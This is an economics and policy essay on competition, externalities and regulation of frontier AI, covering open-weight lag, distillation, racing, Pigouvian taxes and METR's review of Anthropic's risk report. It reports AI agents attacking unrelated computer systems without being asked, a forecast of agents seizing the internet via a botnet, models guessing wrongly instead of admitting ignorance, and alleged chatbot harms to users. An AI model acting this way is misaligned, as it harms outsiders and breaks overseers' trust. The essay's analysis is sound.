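*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days by taking an open-weight model's benchmark score and finding the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship models were roughly two to six months behind at launch, including Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 (130 days). These figures show no sign of the growing lead that the intelligence feedback loop would eventually produce. But Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a growing lead would probably appear first in those models.

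Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. In September it put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average of about four months.

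Benchmarks do not measure whether customers will accept open-weight models as substitutes, but many apparently do. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for its customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume handled by OpenAI's API at the end of March. Revenue shares understate this competition because users pay nothing for the weights and relatively little for the computing. Even so, the three leading companies' share of revenue suggests that many buyers will pay extra for models that are a few months ahead.

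### Distillation

The followers' low costs may depend partly on the leaders. If Epoch AI's two trends still hold, a company that stays t months behind has to spend 2^(−t/4) of what the leader spends now, because the model it copies cost less to train when it was new and has become cheaper to copy since. That is 12.5% for a lag of a year, 35% for six months and 59% for three. Staying only three months behind should therefore be expensive, so a developer that does it on a small budget must have some other advantage.

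One candidate is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's answers serve as worked examples that the follower would otherwise have to produce itself. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The practice is disputed when a developer distils a competitor's model against its terms of use. OpenAI said in January 2025 it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this, and American developers have since made similar accusations against other Chinese companies.

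DeepSeek's V3 model suggests that distillation is at most part of the explanation. GPT-4 had cost about $100 million. V3 came out 21 months later, and its final training run cost a little over $5 million. The ordinary fall in costs would have reduced the cost of matching GPT-4 to about $16 million by then. Better engineering, distillation or both could account for the rest of the saving. V3 was also considerably better than GPT-4, so the saving to explain is somewhat larger than these figures show.

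If followers do rely heavily on distillation, competition is less secure than a three-month lag suggests. A leader could block suspicious accounts, or keep its best model for itself and selected partners. The OECD already counts selective access to the most capable models as a threat to competition. But if leaders cannot stop distillation, competitors get part of the benefit of their research without paying for it, so leaders may invest too little in research. This is the opposite of a natural monopoly problem, and it was Arrow's concern about invention in general. Public evidence does not show which situation is closer to the truth.

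### Chips and cloud computing

The layers beneath the models have different costs. In cloud computing, a second supplier wastes much less, because two companies with half a million chips each spend roughly as much on chips, buildings and electricity as one company with a million, although they do duplicate some software and networks. The more likely reasons Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market are the cost of moving data and software to another provider and their ability to bundle cloud services with other products. Asad Ramzanali, the Vanderbilt institute's director of AI policy, recommends interoperability rules in his talk *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*. These would make switching easier, whereas price control would not.

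Chip design is closer to the textbook case of natural monopoly. A new processor takes years of engineering, which costs far more than making one more copy. Nvidia's hold on the market comes partly from its CUDA software, which many AI programs rely on, so customers who switch have to rewrite code. But high profits have attracted competitors, and Goldstein and Salib point out that Google's own chips now challenge Nvidia's. Goldstein and Salib worry more about these layers than about models, but do not predict how the layers will develop.

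A monopolist in one layer of the AI supply chain can take the profits of all the others. If model developers compete fiercely but have to buy from a single chipmaker, the chipmaker can raise its prices until it takes most of what customers are willing to pay. Regulating the price of AI models would then leave the chipmaker's monopoly in place.

### Which instruments a natural monopoly would support

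Price control is the traditional remedy. Breyer thought it workable for one large firm with steady costs and demand, but AI developers' costs and demand are not steady. The OECD's index implies that quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year. A ceiling based on last year's costs would therefore be about twice the price set by competition. If officials tried to anticipate the fall and set the ceiling too low, developers would cut back on training. Officials would also have to define the product, which is harder for AI than for gas. A cubic metre of gas is much the same from year to year, but an AI developer could comply with a price cap by quietly giving customers a smaller model.

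A duty not to discriminate is easier to justify and does not require a natural monopoly. It applies where a company sells something its own competitors need. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) gives the example of Windsurf, a coding tool that relied on Anthropic's Claude models. In mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off the tool's access to Claude. One of Anthropic's co-founders said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company about to join a rival. Ramzanali and Wheeler would prohibit such refusals and unfair differences in price, speed or quality. They would also stop developers from using customers' data to copy those customers' products. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a similar rule for the United States, modeled on net neutrality for internet providers.

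The benefit of this rule would depend on how easily a customer can change suppliers. A start-up that loses access to one developer can turn to two other large ones or to an open-weight model, but even a three-month disadvantage may be serious for a coding tool. The rule would also need exceptions so that a developer could refuse a customer who is using its model to commit crimes, or ration capacity when chips are short. Distillation makes the rule harder to draft, because a competitor that is copying the model could claim that the developer had cut it off for competing. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already restricts how dominant platforms treat their business customers, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

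Separating business lines goes further than a non-discrimination rule, for example by forbidding cloud companies to own model developers or model developers to sell applications. It removes a company's reason to favour its own products, so officials do not have to judge every refusal to supply a rival. But it also removes the benefits of integration. An integrated company adds one profit margin where two separate companies would each add their own. Google first built its chips for its own use, and they became a rare alternative to Nvidia's. Separation therefore needs evidence of repeated abuse that a non-discrimination rule failed to stop, and a single case like Windsurf's is not enough.

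### AI as a public utility

The case for regulation in *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman 2026) does not depend on natural monopoly either. Sitaraman describes public utilities as services that other activities depend on and in which competition works poorly. The cause may be natural monopoly, natural oligopoly, network effects, high switching costs, or a need for firms to connect to each other. He asks which layers of AI warrant regulation and which tools suit each layer, and he stresses that utility law has never followed a single model. Its aims have included reliable service and universal access as well as fair prices.

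This position is more defensible than treating every AI company like a water company, and proving that AI is not a natural monopoly does not refute it. But its test for a utility is so loose that almost any widely used service could qualify. Sitaraman says that lawmakers decided what counted as a utility by analogy more than by checklist, and his historical examples include slaughterhouses and blacksmiths. The history shows that legislatures may regulate AI in this way, but not that they would improve on the present market, which is the comparison Demsetz asked for.

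Goldstein and Salib had already argued against the most intrusive version of the idea, in which the state supervises one dominant developer. Officials would then have to decide what a good model is and which research to fund. They argue that nobody can forecast AI well enough to do this, so it is better to let several companies make large bets, most of which will fail. They object less to tools that increase competition. They doubt that a government-funded developer could win at the frontier, but would support one that pursued a goal the market neglects.

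The remaining dispute is mostly about timing. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, blame the concentration of today's technology markets on the failure to regulate search engines, app stores and cloud services when they were new, and ask Congress to create an expert agency. Korinek and Vipra caution against designing AI policy around the problems of those earlier platforms, since AI models differ from them in important ways. The OECD sees risks on both sides: early rules may discourage innovation, while late ones may come after a few companies are too entrenched to dislodge. For models, the evidence so far favours close monitoring and strict merger control over utility regulation. The case for acting now is stronger in cloud computing, an older market with stable leaders.

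### Power without monopoly

Some people who call AI companies monopolies worry less about prices than about who will control a technology that governments, armies and employers may come to depend on. Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI comes to do most intellectual work, the companies that control it could gain unprecedented power that extends well beyond the economy.

Competition would not necessarily prevent this. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue but compete so hard that they keep only 1% of it as profit. Any of them could still cause a crisis by withdrawing its service, even though none could overcharge its customers. The OECD raises a similar concern that other countries may come to depend on the United States and China, which produce nearly all the leading models.

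Public alternatives, limits on political spending, and legal checks on how governments may use AI address this concern more directly than a price cap does. Utility regulation could even make the problem worse if it protected one company from competitors in return for obeying officials, as broadcast licensing did.

### Why these instruments do not make a model safe

Regulating a dangerous model's price does not make it less dangerous, and a lower price may increase the harm because more people can afford to misuse it. Non-discrimination rules widen access, and separation changes who owns a developer without changing how it trains or tests its models. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI may help terrorists make biological weapons or may escape human control. They want governments to regulate those risks, but not with tools designed to limit market power.

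Competition policy can also work against safety. Korinek and Vipra point out that releasing a model's weights is good for competition but may be unacceptable if the model is dangerous, and that competing developers may neglect safety. They conclude that if the risks become serious enough, governments may have to accept less competition to reduce them. A monopoly would not guarantee safety, however, because a single developer can also be careless.

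An agency could write safety conditions into a utility licence, much as the FCC attached duties about programmes to broadcast licences. But it would have to justify those conditions with evidence that the models are dangerous, and that evidence would support safety rules equally well if forty companies sold the models.

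## Harm to outsiders

AI safety rules mostly aim to protect those who neither make the models nor pay for them, such as a hospital that a criminal hacks with a model's help. Economists call such harm an externality. Unlike scarcity or natural monopoly, this justification for regulation does concern danger. But people use "externality" for nearly any bad consequence of a product, and many of those are not market failures.

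### What counts as an externality

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. A developer keeps selling access to a model as long as each extra sale brings in more than it costs the developer. If each sale also harms strangers, sales should stop earlier, at the point where

value of one more sale = developer's cost + harm to outsiders

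The developer has no reason to stop there, because it does not pay for the harm.

To count as a market failure, the harm has to reach outsiders directly, through their health, property or costs. When a new bakery takes customers from an old one, the old baker loses money without having agreed to it, but customers get cheaper or better bread. Economists call a loss that passes through prices a pecuniary externality, and they don't normally count it as a market failure, because other people gain at least as much as the loser loses.

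A worker displaced by AI is the hard case. Suppose a translator charges $60 a document and could earn $40 in the same time by teaching. An AI service that costs $10 a document to run takes over her work and charges $25. For each document, she loses $20, the customer saves $35 and the AI company makes $15, so the three together are $30 better off. Blocking the service would save her $20 a document but cost the customer and the company $50.

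If she can't find other work, she loses the whole $60 and the three together are $10 worse off, because the service spends $10 on computing to replace time that has no other use. In principle, she could prevent this by offering to translate for $9. If a minimum wage or a fixed pay scale rules that out, the switch to AI is wasteful.

When AI displaces a worker, taxpayers fund her unemployment benefit and lose the tax on her income. She probably could not have bought insurance against her profession becoming obsolete, and Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that losses caused by price changes can be inefficient when people can't buy such insurance. These are good reasons for unemployment insurance, retraining and perhaps redistribution, especially if AI displaces many people at once. They don't support safety rules, since a perfectly safe model would displace her just as fast.

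Externalities can also be benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that other companies can adopt safety methods once somebody publishes them. Suppose a method costs $30 million to develop and is worth $20 million to each of four developers. It is worth $80 million in total, but no developer will pay for it alone. A subsidy of slightly more than $10 million would make it worthwhile for one of them to do so. Research that makes models more capable also spills over to competitors, though this also does harm if it gives everyone less time to make the models safe.

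### The Pigouvian tax

In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed the standard remedy, a tax equal to the harm an activity does to outsiders. Suppose a developer expects $100 million in profit from a new model that has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of damage to outsiders, an expected harm of $50 million. A safeguard costs $20 million and reduces the chance to 1%.

| Developer's choice | Profit before tax | Expected harm, and so the tax | Profit after tax |
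|---|---|---|---|
| Release without the safeguard | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Release with the safeguard | $80 million | $10 million | $70 million |
| Do not release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the tax, the developer would make $20 million more by skipping the safeguard, but the tax makes using it more profitable. If the safeguard cost $45 million, the developer would skip it and pay the higher tax. That is also the right result, because spending $45 million to prevent $40 million of expected harm is wasteful. A rule that required the safeguard regardless of cost would force the developer to spend that money anyway.

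The tax's weakness is that officials have to know the probabilities. If they put the risk without the safeguard at 2% instead of 5%, the tax for skipping it falls to $20 million and the developer goes back to skipping it. Before a new AI model is released, regulators have little evidence comparable to the chimney measurements that pollution regulators can take.

### Could the victims bargain instead?

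An externality is not always a market failure. Preventing the harm may cost more than it is worth, as with the $45 million safeguard, or the people affected may settle the matter themselves, as Coase's neighbours do.

In the first example, the $20 million safeguard prevents $40 million of expected harm, so a deal could leave everyone better off. Suppose 100 million people share the risk equally. The safeguard is worth 40 cents to each of them, and the developer would install it for 20 cents from each. But if it costs a dollar to find each person, explain the risk and collect the money, arranging the deal costs $100 million. Each person would also do better by letting the others pay. Giving the potential victims a right to safety doesn't help, because the developer would then need 100 million permissions and any one person could hold out for more money.

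Large organisations can sometimes bargain on behalf of individuals. Banks that have to reimburse customers for fraud have a reason to press a handful of developers for better safeguards. Insurers that cover cyberattacks could do the same, but the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. Private bargaining may therefore deal with some concentrated losses, but it will not work for small or unforeseen harms spread over millions of people.

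### Which harms fit

| Claimed externality of frontier AI | Who bears the cost | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents by a developer's own AI agents | Organisations with no connection to the developer | Very well |
| Cyberattacks and fraud by users | Victims of the crimes | Well, though the user is also responsible |
| Local costs of data centres | Neighbours and other electricity customers | Mostly well, but model safety has nothing to do with it |
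| Losses on AI borrowing | Mainly lenders and shareholders, sometimes taxpayers | Partly |
| Pressure on rivals to hurry | Rivals, and the public if they become careless | Poorly on its own, but it makes other harms worse |

Accidents are the clearest case of harm to outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task without being asked to. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from the head of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, although he says that similar, less severe incidents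 have happened at Anthropic too.

If an AI developer's agents damage another company's systems, that company can identify the developer and sue it. Existing law may therefore be enough for small accidents, but it is much less reassuring for damage on the scale Amodei has in mind.

Data centres expose their neighbours to noise, carbon emissions and exhaust from gas turbines, which are ordinary externalities. Whether higher electricity bills are too depends on why they rise. If a data centre's demand pushes up the market price of power, other customers lose what generators gain, so the loss is pecuniary. But if a utility builds a $300 million power line for the data centre and spreads the cost over a million households, each household pays $300 for a line it did not ask for. Charging the data centre for the line solves this. Neighbours also have a local government that can refuse planning permission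 or ask for compensation, so they are better placed to bargain than the victims of a cyberattack.

Guerreiro and colleagues include threats to financial stability among AI's externalities. Borrowing to build data centres is only partly an example, because a bank that loses money on such a loan agreed to it and charged interest for the risk. Outsiders lose if the bank's failure spreads to other banks or if taxpayers have to rescue it. Loans for office blocks carry the same danger, and regulators usually respond by making banks hold more capital against risky loans, whatever the borrower is building.

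### Why charge the developer for what users do?

When a criminal uses an AI model to defraud someone, the case for charging the developer as well as the criminal depends on how well punishing the criminal deters fraud. Suppose each fraudster does $10,000 of damage and the police catch 2% of them. The fine would have to be $500,000 for its expected cost to equal the harm, and few fraudsters could pay that. Many also live in countries where the victim's police have no power.

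The developer is easier to find and may be able to prevent the harm more cheaply. Suppose it can block 60% of the fraudsters for $4 million by monitoring accounts and training the model to refuse certain requests. That would prevent $6 million of fraud, so it is worth doing, but a developer that bears none of the losses has little reason to spend the money. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 for the general principle that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply.

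This principle does not make developers responsible for everything their customers do. A knife maker cannot tell which buyers will use its knives to hurt someone, and we don't hold it responsible for stabbings. A developer that runs its own servers can tell more about its users, but its filters also block honest ones, such as security researchers who need to study attacks, and the burden on them counts against filtering.

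A safeguard also prevents less harm when criminals can switch to another tool. If half of the blocked fraudsters switch to an open-weight model, the $4 million safeguard prevents only $3 million of fraud and is no longer worth its cost. Developers should therefore pay only for the harm their model makes possible beyond what criminals could do with existing tools. This justification for regulation is strongest for the most capable models, at least until competitors catch up, and weak for models that can do only what older ones could.

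### Racing

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. When a slow developer loses sales to a fast one, the loss is pecuniary, like an old baker's loss of customers to a new one, although many people call this pressure an externality. The pressure harms outsiders only if the slow developer responds by cutting its testing short.

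Suppose developers A and B compete for $200 million in profit. They split it equally if they release at the same time. If one releases early and the other spends three more months on testing, the early one gets $160 million and the other $40 million. The extra testing costs $10 million. A developer that skips it loses $30 million on repairs and angry customers, and its model does an expected $80 million of harm to outsiders, compared with $10 million for a tested model. In millions of dollars:

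| | B tests longer | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests longer** | A 90, B 90, outsiders −20 | A 30, B 130, outsiders −90 |
| **A releases early** | A 130, B 30, outsiders −90 | A 70, B 70, outsiders −160 |

If B tests longer, A makes $130 million by releasing early and $90 million by testing longer too. If B releases early, A makes $70 million by releasing early and $30 million by testing longer. A therefore releases early whatever B does, and B does the same for the same reason. Each makes $70 million, when each would have made $90 million if both had tested longer, and outsiders bear eight times as much harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

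A Pigouvian tax, which charges each developer for the expected harm of its own model, ends the race without any agreement between developers. It adds $70 million to the cost of releasing early. A then does better by testing, whether B tests ($80 million instead of $50 million) or releases early ($20 million instead of a $10 million loss). So competition is dangerous in this example mainly because developers don't pay for the harm they cause.

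Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies attract the best employees and other companies copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. The effect may well exist, but Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is "very real". In the payoff table, a reputation for care would have to be worth more than $40 million to make longer testing the better choice.

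### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic tried slowing down alone in November 2026. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to Amodei, whose explanation StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. He considers six weeks very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

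The delay may have given everyone else very little extra time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The estimate is low partly because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The model also covers events that have not happened yet, and it doesn't count any benefit from better security.

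Waiting periods look more effective. Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research on more capable models until 14 days after training it, and Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimates that the longer wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock say the delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures would add nearly that much time. The mathematician Häggström (2026),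 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day commitment so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless.

### Agreements to slow down

If slowing down alone hurts a developer and achieves little, developers could agree to slow down together. But antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. In September 2026 Amodei argued that some forms of coordination would need government support. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

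Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in a personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026). Hanley and Rao (2026), who write about monopoly for the Washington Monthly, call the request for an exemption a ruse. A lawsuit filed in September claims that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had already coordinated to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers (AP, 2026).

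The payoff table shows why suspicion is reasonable. Each developer gains $20 million if both test longer, but the table leaves out customers, who have to wait three months for better models. If having the models sooner is worth more than $180 million to customers, beyond what they pay, the agreement makes society worse off even though both developers gain. The developers' willingness to sign is therefore no evidence that slowing down is in the public interest.

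The charge that leading companies are shutting out competitors is less convincing when their agreement is purely voluntary. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so a three-month pause by the leaders alone would let its developer catch up. The risk of shutting out competitors is greater when an exemption comes with rules that smaller companies cannot afford to follow, which is the combination Ferguson objected to.

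In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a survey of antitrust experts. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. The most common view was that existing law can distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel, but guidance from the agencies would help. The Justice Department, for example, can issue a business review letter, which tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One respondent doubted that agencies may weigh safety against competition at all, citing the *National Society of Professional Engineers* case. In that 1978 decision, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to ban competitive bidding to keep buildings safe.

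Guidance seems enough for sharing test methods or reporting incidents, but not for an agreement among developers to slow down, because the outsiders it should protect are not parties to it. Developers would choose the delay that suits them best and ignore most of the $140 million reduction in harm to others. A legal waiting period for every developer would need no exemption, and legislators could weigh the interests of customers and the public.

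Neither an agreement nor an American law would bind Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than that lead, and so would probably require an international deal. Amodei also wants international coordination, but seems to think much can be achieved without it. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to make these systems safe.

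### When developers and regulators disagree about the harm

A Pigouvian tax needs an estimate of harm, and for frontier AI even experts disagree wildly about it. Guerreiro and colleagues built a model of this problem. It has one developer, many households and two periods:

1. The developer, as a monopolist, charges each household the full value of a licence.
2. Each licence also does a little harm to every household, including those that do not use the model.
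3. In the first period, the developer sells to everyone, to nobody, or to a limited group of testers. A larger group is more likely to reveal how harmful the model is.
4. In the second period, the developer sells to everyone or withdraws the model.

Suppose there are a million households and a licence is worth $100. The regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that each licence does $30 of harm in total and a 60% chance that it does $230, so the expected harm is $150 and immediate release to everyone would be a mistake. The developer thinks the chance of low harm is 70%, which makes the expected harm $90. For simplicity, assume that the developer suffers none of the harm and that both sides would read the test results in the same way.

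The state could tax the developer afterwards for the harm it has done. This would work perfectly if both sides had the same beliefs. But the optimistic developer expects to pay $90 in tax on a licence it can sell for $100, so it releases the model to everyone at once.

Alternatively, the regulator can charge its own estimate of $150 in advance. That stops the immediate release, since the developer would lose $50 on every licence. It may still accept this loss on some testers, because good results would reduce the second-period tax to $30 and leave a profit of $70 on each of a million licences. The best number of testers is

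μ = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ

where N is the number of households, κ the number of testers that makes an answer certain, and α a number below 1 that measures how quickly testing yields information. Λ is the expected future gain per household from learning the answer, divided by the net cost of one more tester. Suppose κ is 500,000, α is 0.5 and the two periods count equally. For the regulator, Λ is 0.4 × $70 / $50 = 0.56, which gives 156,800 testers. For the developer, Λ is 0.7 × $70 / $50 = 0.98, and it wants 480,200. It tests on too many people because it is too confident that the test will pay off.

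The regulator could correct this by taxing optimistic developers more if it knew what each developer believed. But it would have to ask them, and they would pretend to be pessimists to pay less. A single rate has to suit the average developer, so some developers would still test on too many people and others on too few.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a limit on the number of testers, followed by a decision to release or withdraw the model. Every developer at least as optimistic as the regulator wants 156,800 testers or more, so the limit produces the right number without the regulator having to know what any of them believe. Over both periods, the regulator expects the following results:

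| Policy | Users in the first period | Expected net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on actual harm | 1,000,000 | −$22.0 million |
| Tax on the regulator's estimate | 480,200 | $3.4 million |
| Limited test, then a release decision | 156,800 | $7.8 million |

The comparison is with a flat tax per licence. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax confiscating the revenue of any developer that exceeds the limit works just as well, though this is the same rule enforced through a tax. They also accept that taxing actual harm works well where developers know much more than regulators, the two sides disagree little, and courts can measure the damage and collect payment for it.

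The result depends heavily on several assumptions. The model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right that expected harm is only $90, immediate release is worthwhile and the limit delays a useful product. Guerreiro and colleagues mention regulatory capture as a risk, but the regulator in their model has no interests of its own and makes its decisions at no cost. The model therefore leaves out the comparison with an actual agency that Demsetz would have asked for.

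The result also depends on developers being at least as optimistic as the regulator. That seems likely for most companies, though a limit cannot make an unusually worried developer test more.

A sole developer has no competitor to take its market during the test, but when developers compete, one that has to wait may lose most of its market to a foreign company outside the regulator's reach, and the harm may happen anyway. The limit therefore works best when it covers every company close to the frontier.

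The developer must also be able to withdraw a test release. The paper's example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights would have to test the model on its own servers first, because publication can't be undone. Under the paper's formal model, an irreversible release should be allowed if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, and forbidden otherwise.

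Most importantly, a limited test has to reveal the harm. Fraud that many users attempt will probably show up in a test with 156,800 people. Political polarisation may take years to appear, and an attack that only one user in ten million would attempt will probably not show up. For such harms, the regulator may have to decide whether to allow release after learning almost nothing from the test.

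## What buyers and governments cannot see

A limited test protects the public only if the regulator learns what the developer learns from it. But developers know much more about their models than customers and officials do, and this information asymmetry is itself a justification for regulation.

### The market for lemons

George Akerlof described in 1970 how a gap between what sellers and buyers know can ruin a market. His example was used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they don't sell.

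Something similar could happen to AI models. Suppose three developers sell agents that pay a company's invoices. The agents look alike in a demonstration, but the developers have spent different amounts on teaching them to spot forged invoices. The yearly figures per customer are:

| Model | Cost to supply | Worth to the customer | Gain from a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $800 | $1,000 | $200 |
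| Average | $600 | $700 | $100 |
| Careless | $300 | $400 | $100 |

If customers could tell the models apart, all three would sell, for a total gain of $400. Customers who can't will pay at most $700, the models' average worth. The careful developer would lose $100 at that price, so it leaves the market. The two remaining models are worth $550 on average, which is less than the middle model costs to supply, so its developer leaves too. Without anyone lying, only the careless model is left, and the total gain falls to $100.

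Unlike the owner of a used car, an AI developer can do a lot about the quality of what it sells. A careful developer might therefore stay in the market but stop spending on precautions that its customers never see. Safe models would then disappear, just as they would if careful developers left.

Akerlof's model covers only safety that customers would pay for. Harm to strangers is an externality that informing customers won't correct, but officials need the same information to set a tax or a safety rule.

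### What a customer can check

The severity of the lemons problem depends on when buyers can discover a product's quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished between qualities that buyers can check before purchase and those they discover through use. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third kind, which buyers can hardly ever check.

| When the customer can check | Economists' term | Examples for an AI model |
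|---|---|---|
| Before buying | Search quality | Price, speed, results on a few of the customer's own tasks |
| After using it | Experience quality | How often it makes mistakes in daily work |
| Hardly ever | Credence quality | How well the developer protects stored conversations; how the model behaves in rare situations |

Most customers pay by the month or by the token and can switch, so a developer that disappoints them loses their business fairly quickly. The main problem is credence qualities, which customers can't judge even after using a product. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 100,000. Someone who has 1,000 conversations a year has about a 1% chance of seeing such an answer that year. An outside tester who runs 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance. A developer that hosts a billion conversations could find about 10,000 dangerous answers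 in its own records.

### Performance and consumer safety

Developers know only a little more than customers about a model's ordinary performance, because outsiders measure it and publish the results. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models from many developers, bases 60% of its Intelligence Index on questions or answers that it keeps private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test.

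The firm also publishes results that developers would rather not advertise. One of its tests measures how often a model guesses at factual questions instead of admitting that it doesn't know. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

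If two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, one that guesses wrongly on 59% of the remaining questions gives about 24 wrong answers, while one that does so on 4% gives about two. Avoiding false answers counts for only 5% of the index, so the overall ranking, in which GPT-6.2 Astra came second, shows little of this difference. But a business that cares about it can look up the separate figure, and no law is needed to produce that figure.

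Consumers can see less, especially about safety. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they claim that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

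No court has decided these claims. If the states prove that OpenAI knew of dangers that parents did not know about, this will be a clear case of information asymmetry, and one that existing consumer protection law can address. The law's weakness is that a lawsuit usually comes after somebody has been hurt. If OpenAI did not know of the dangers either, a duty to publish what it knew would not have helped, but a duty to investigate might have.

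### What Anthropic showed METR

Officials' knowledge of frontier AI safety depends heavily on what developers choose to show them. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and has read some of Anthropic's unpublished material.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

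Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light.

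Anthropic gave the reviewers its internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who had only the public version would therefore have overestimated that monitoring.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments.

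METR's next project was more thorough. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

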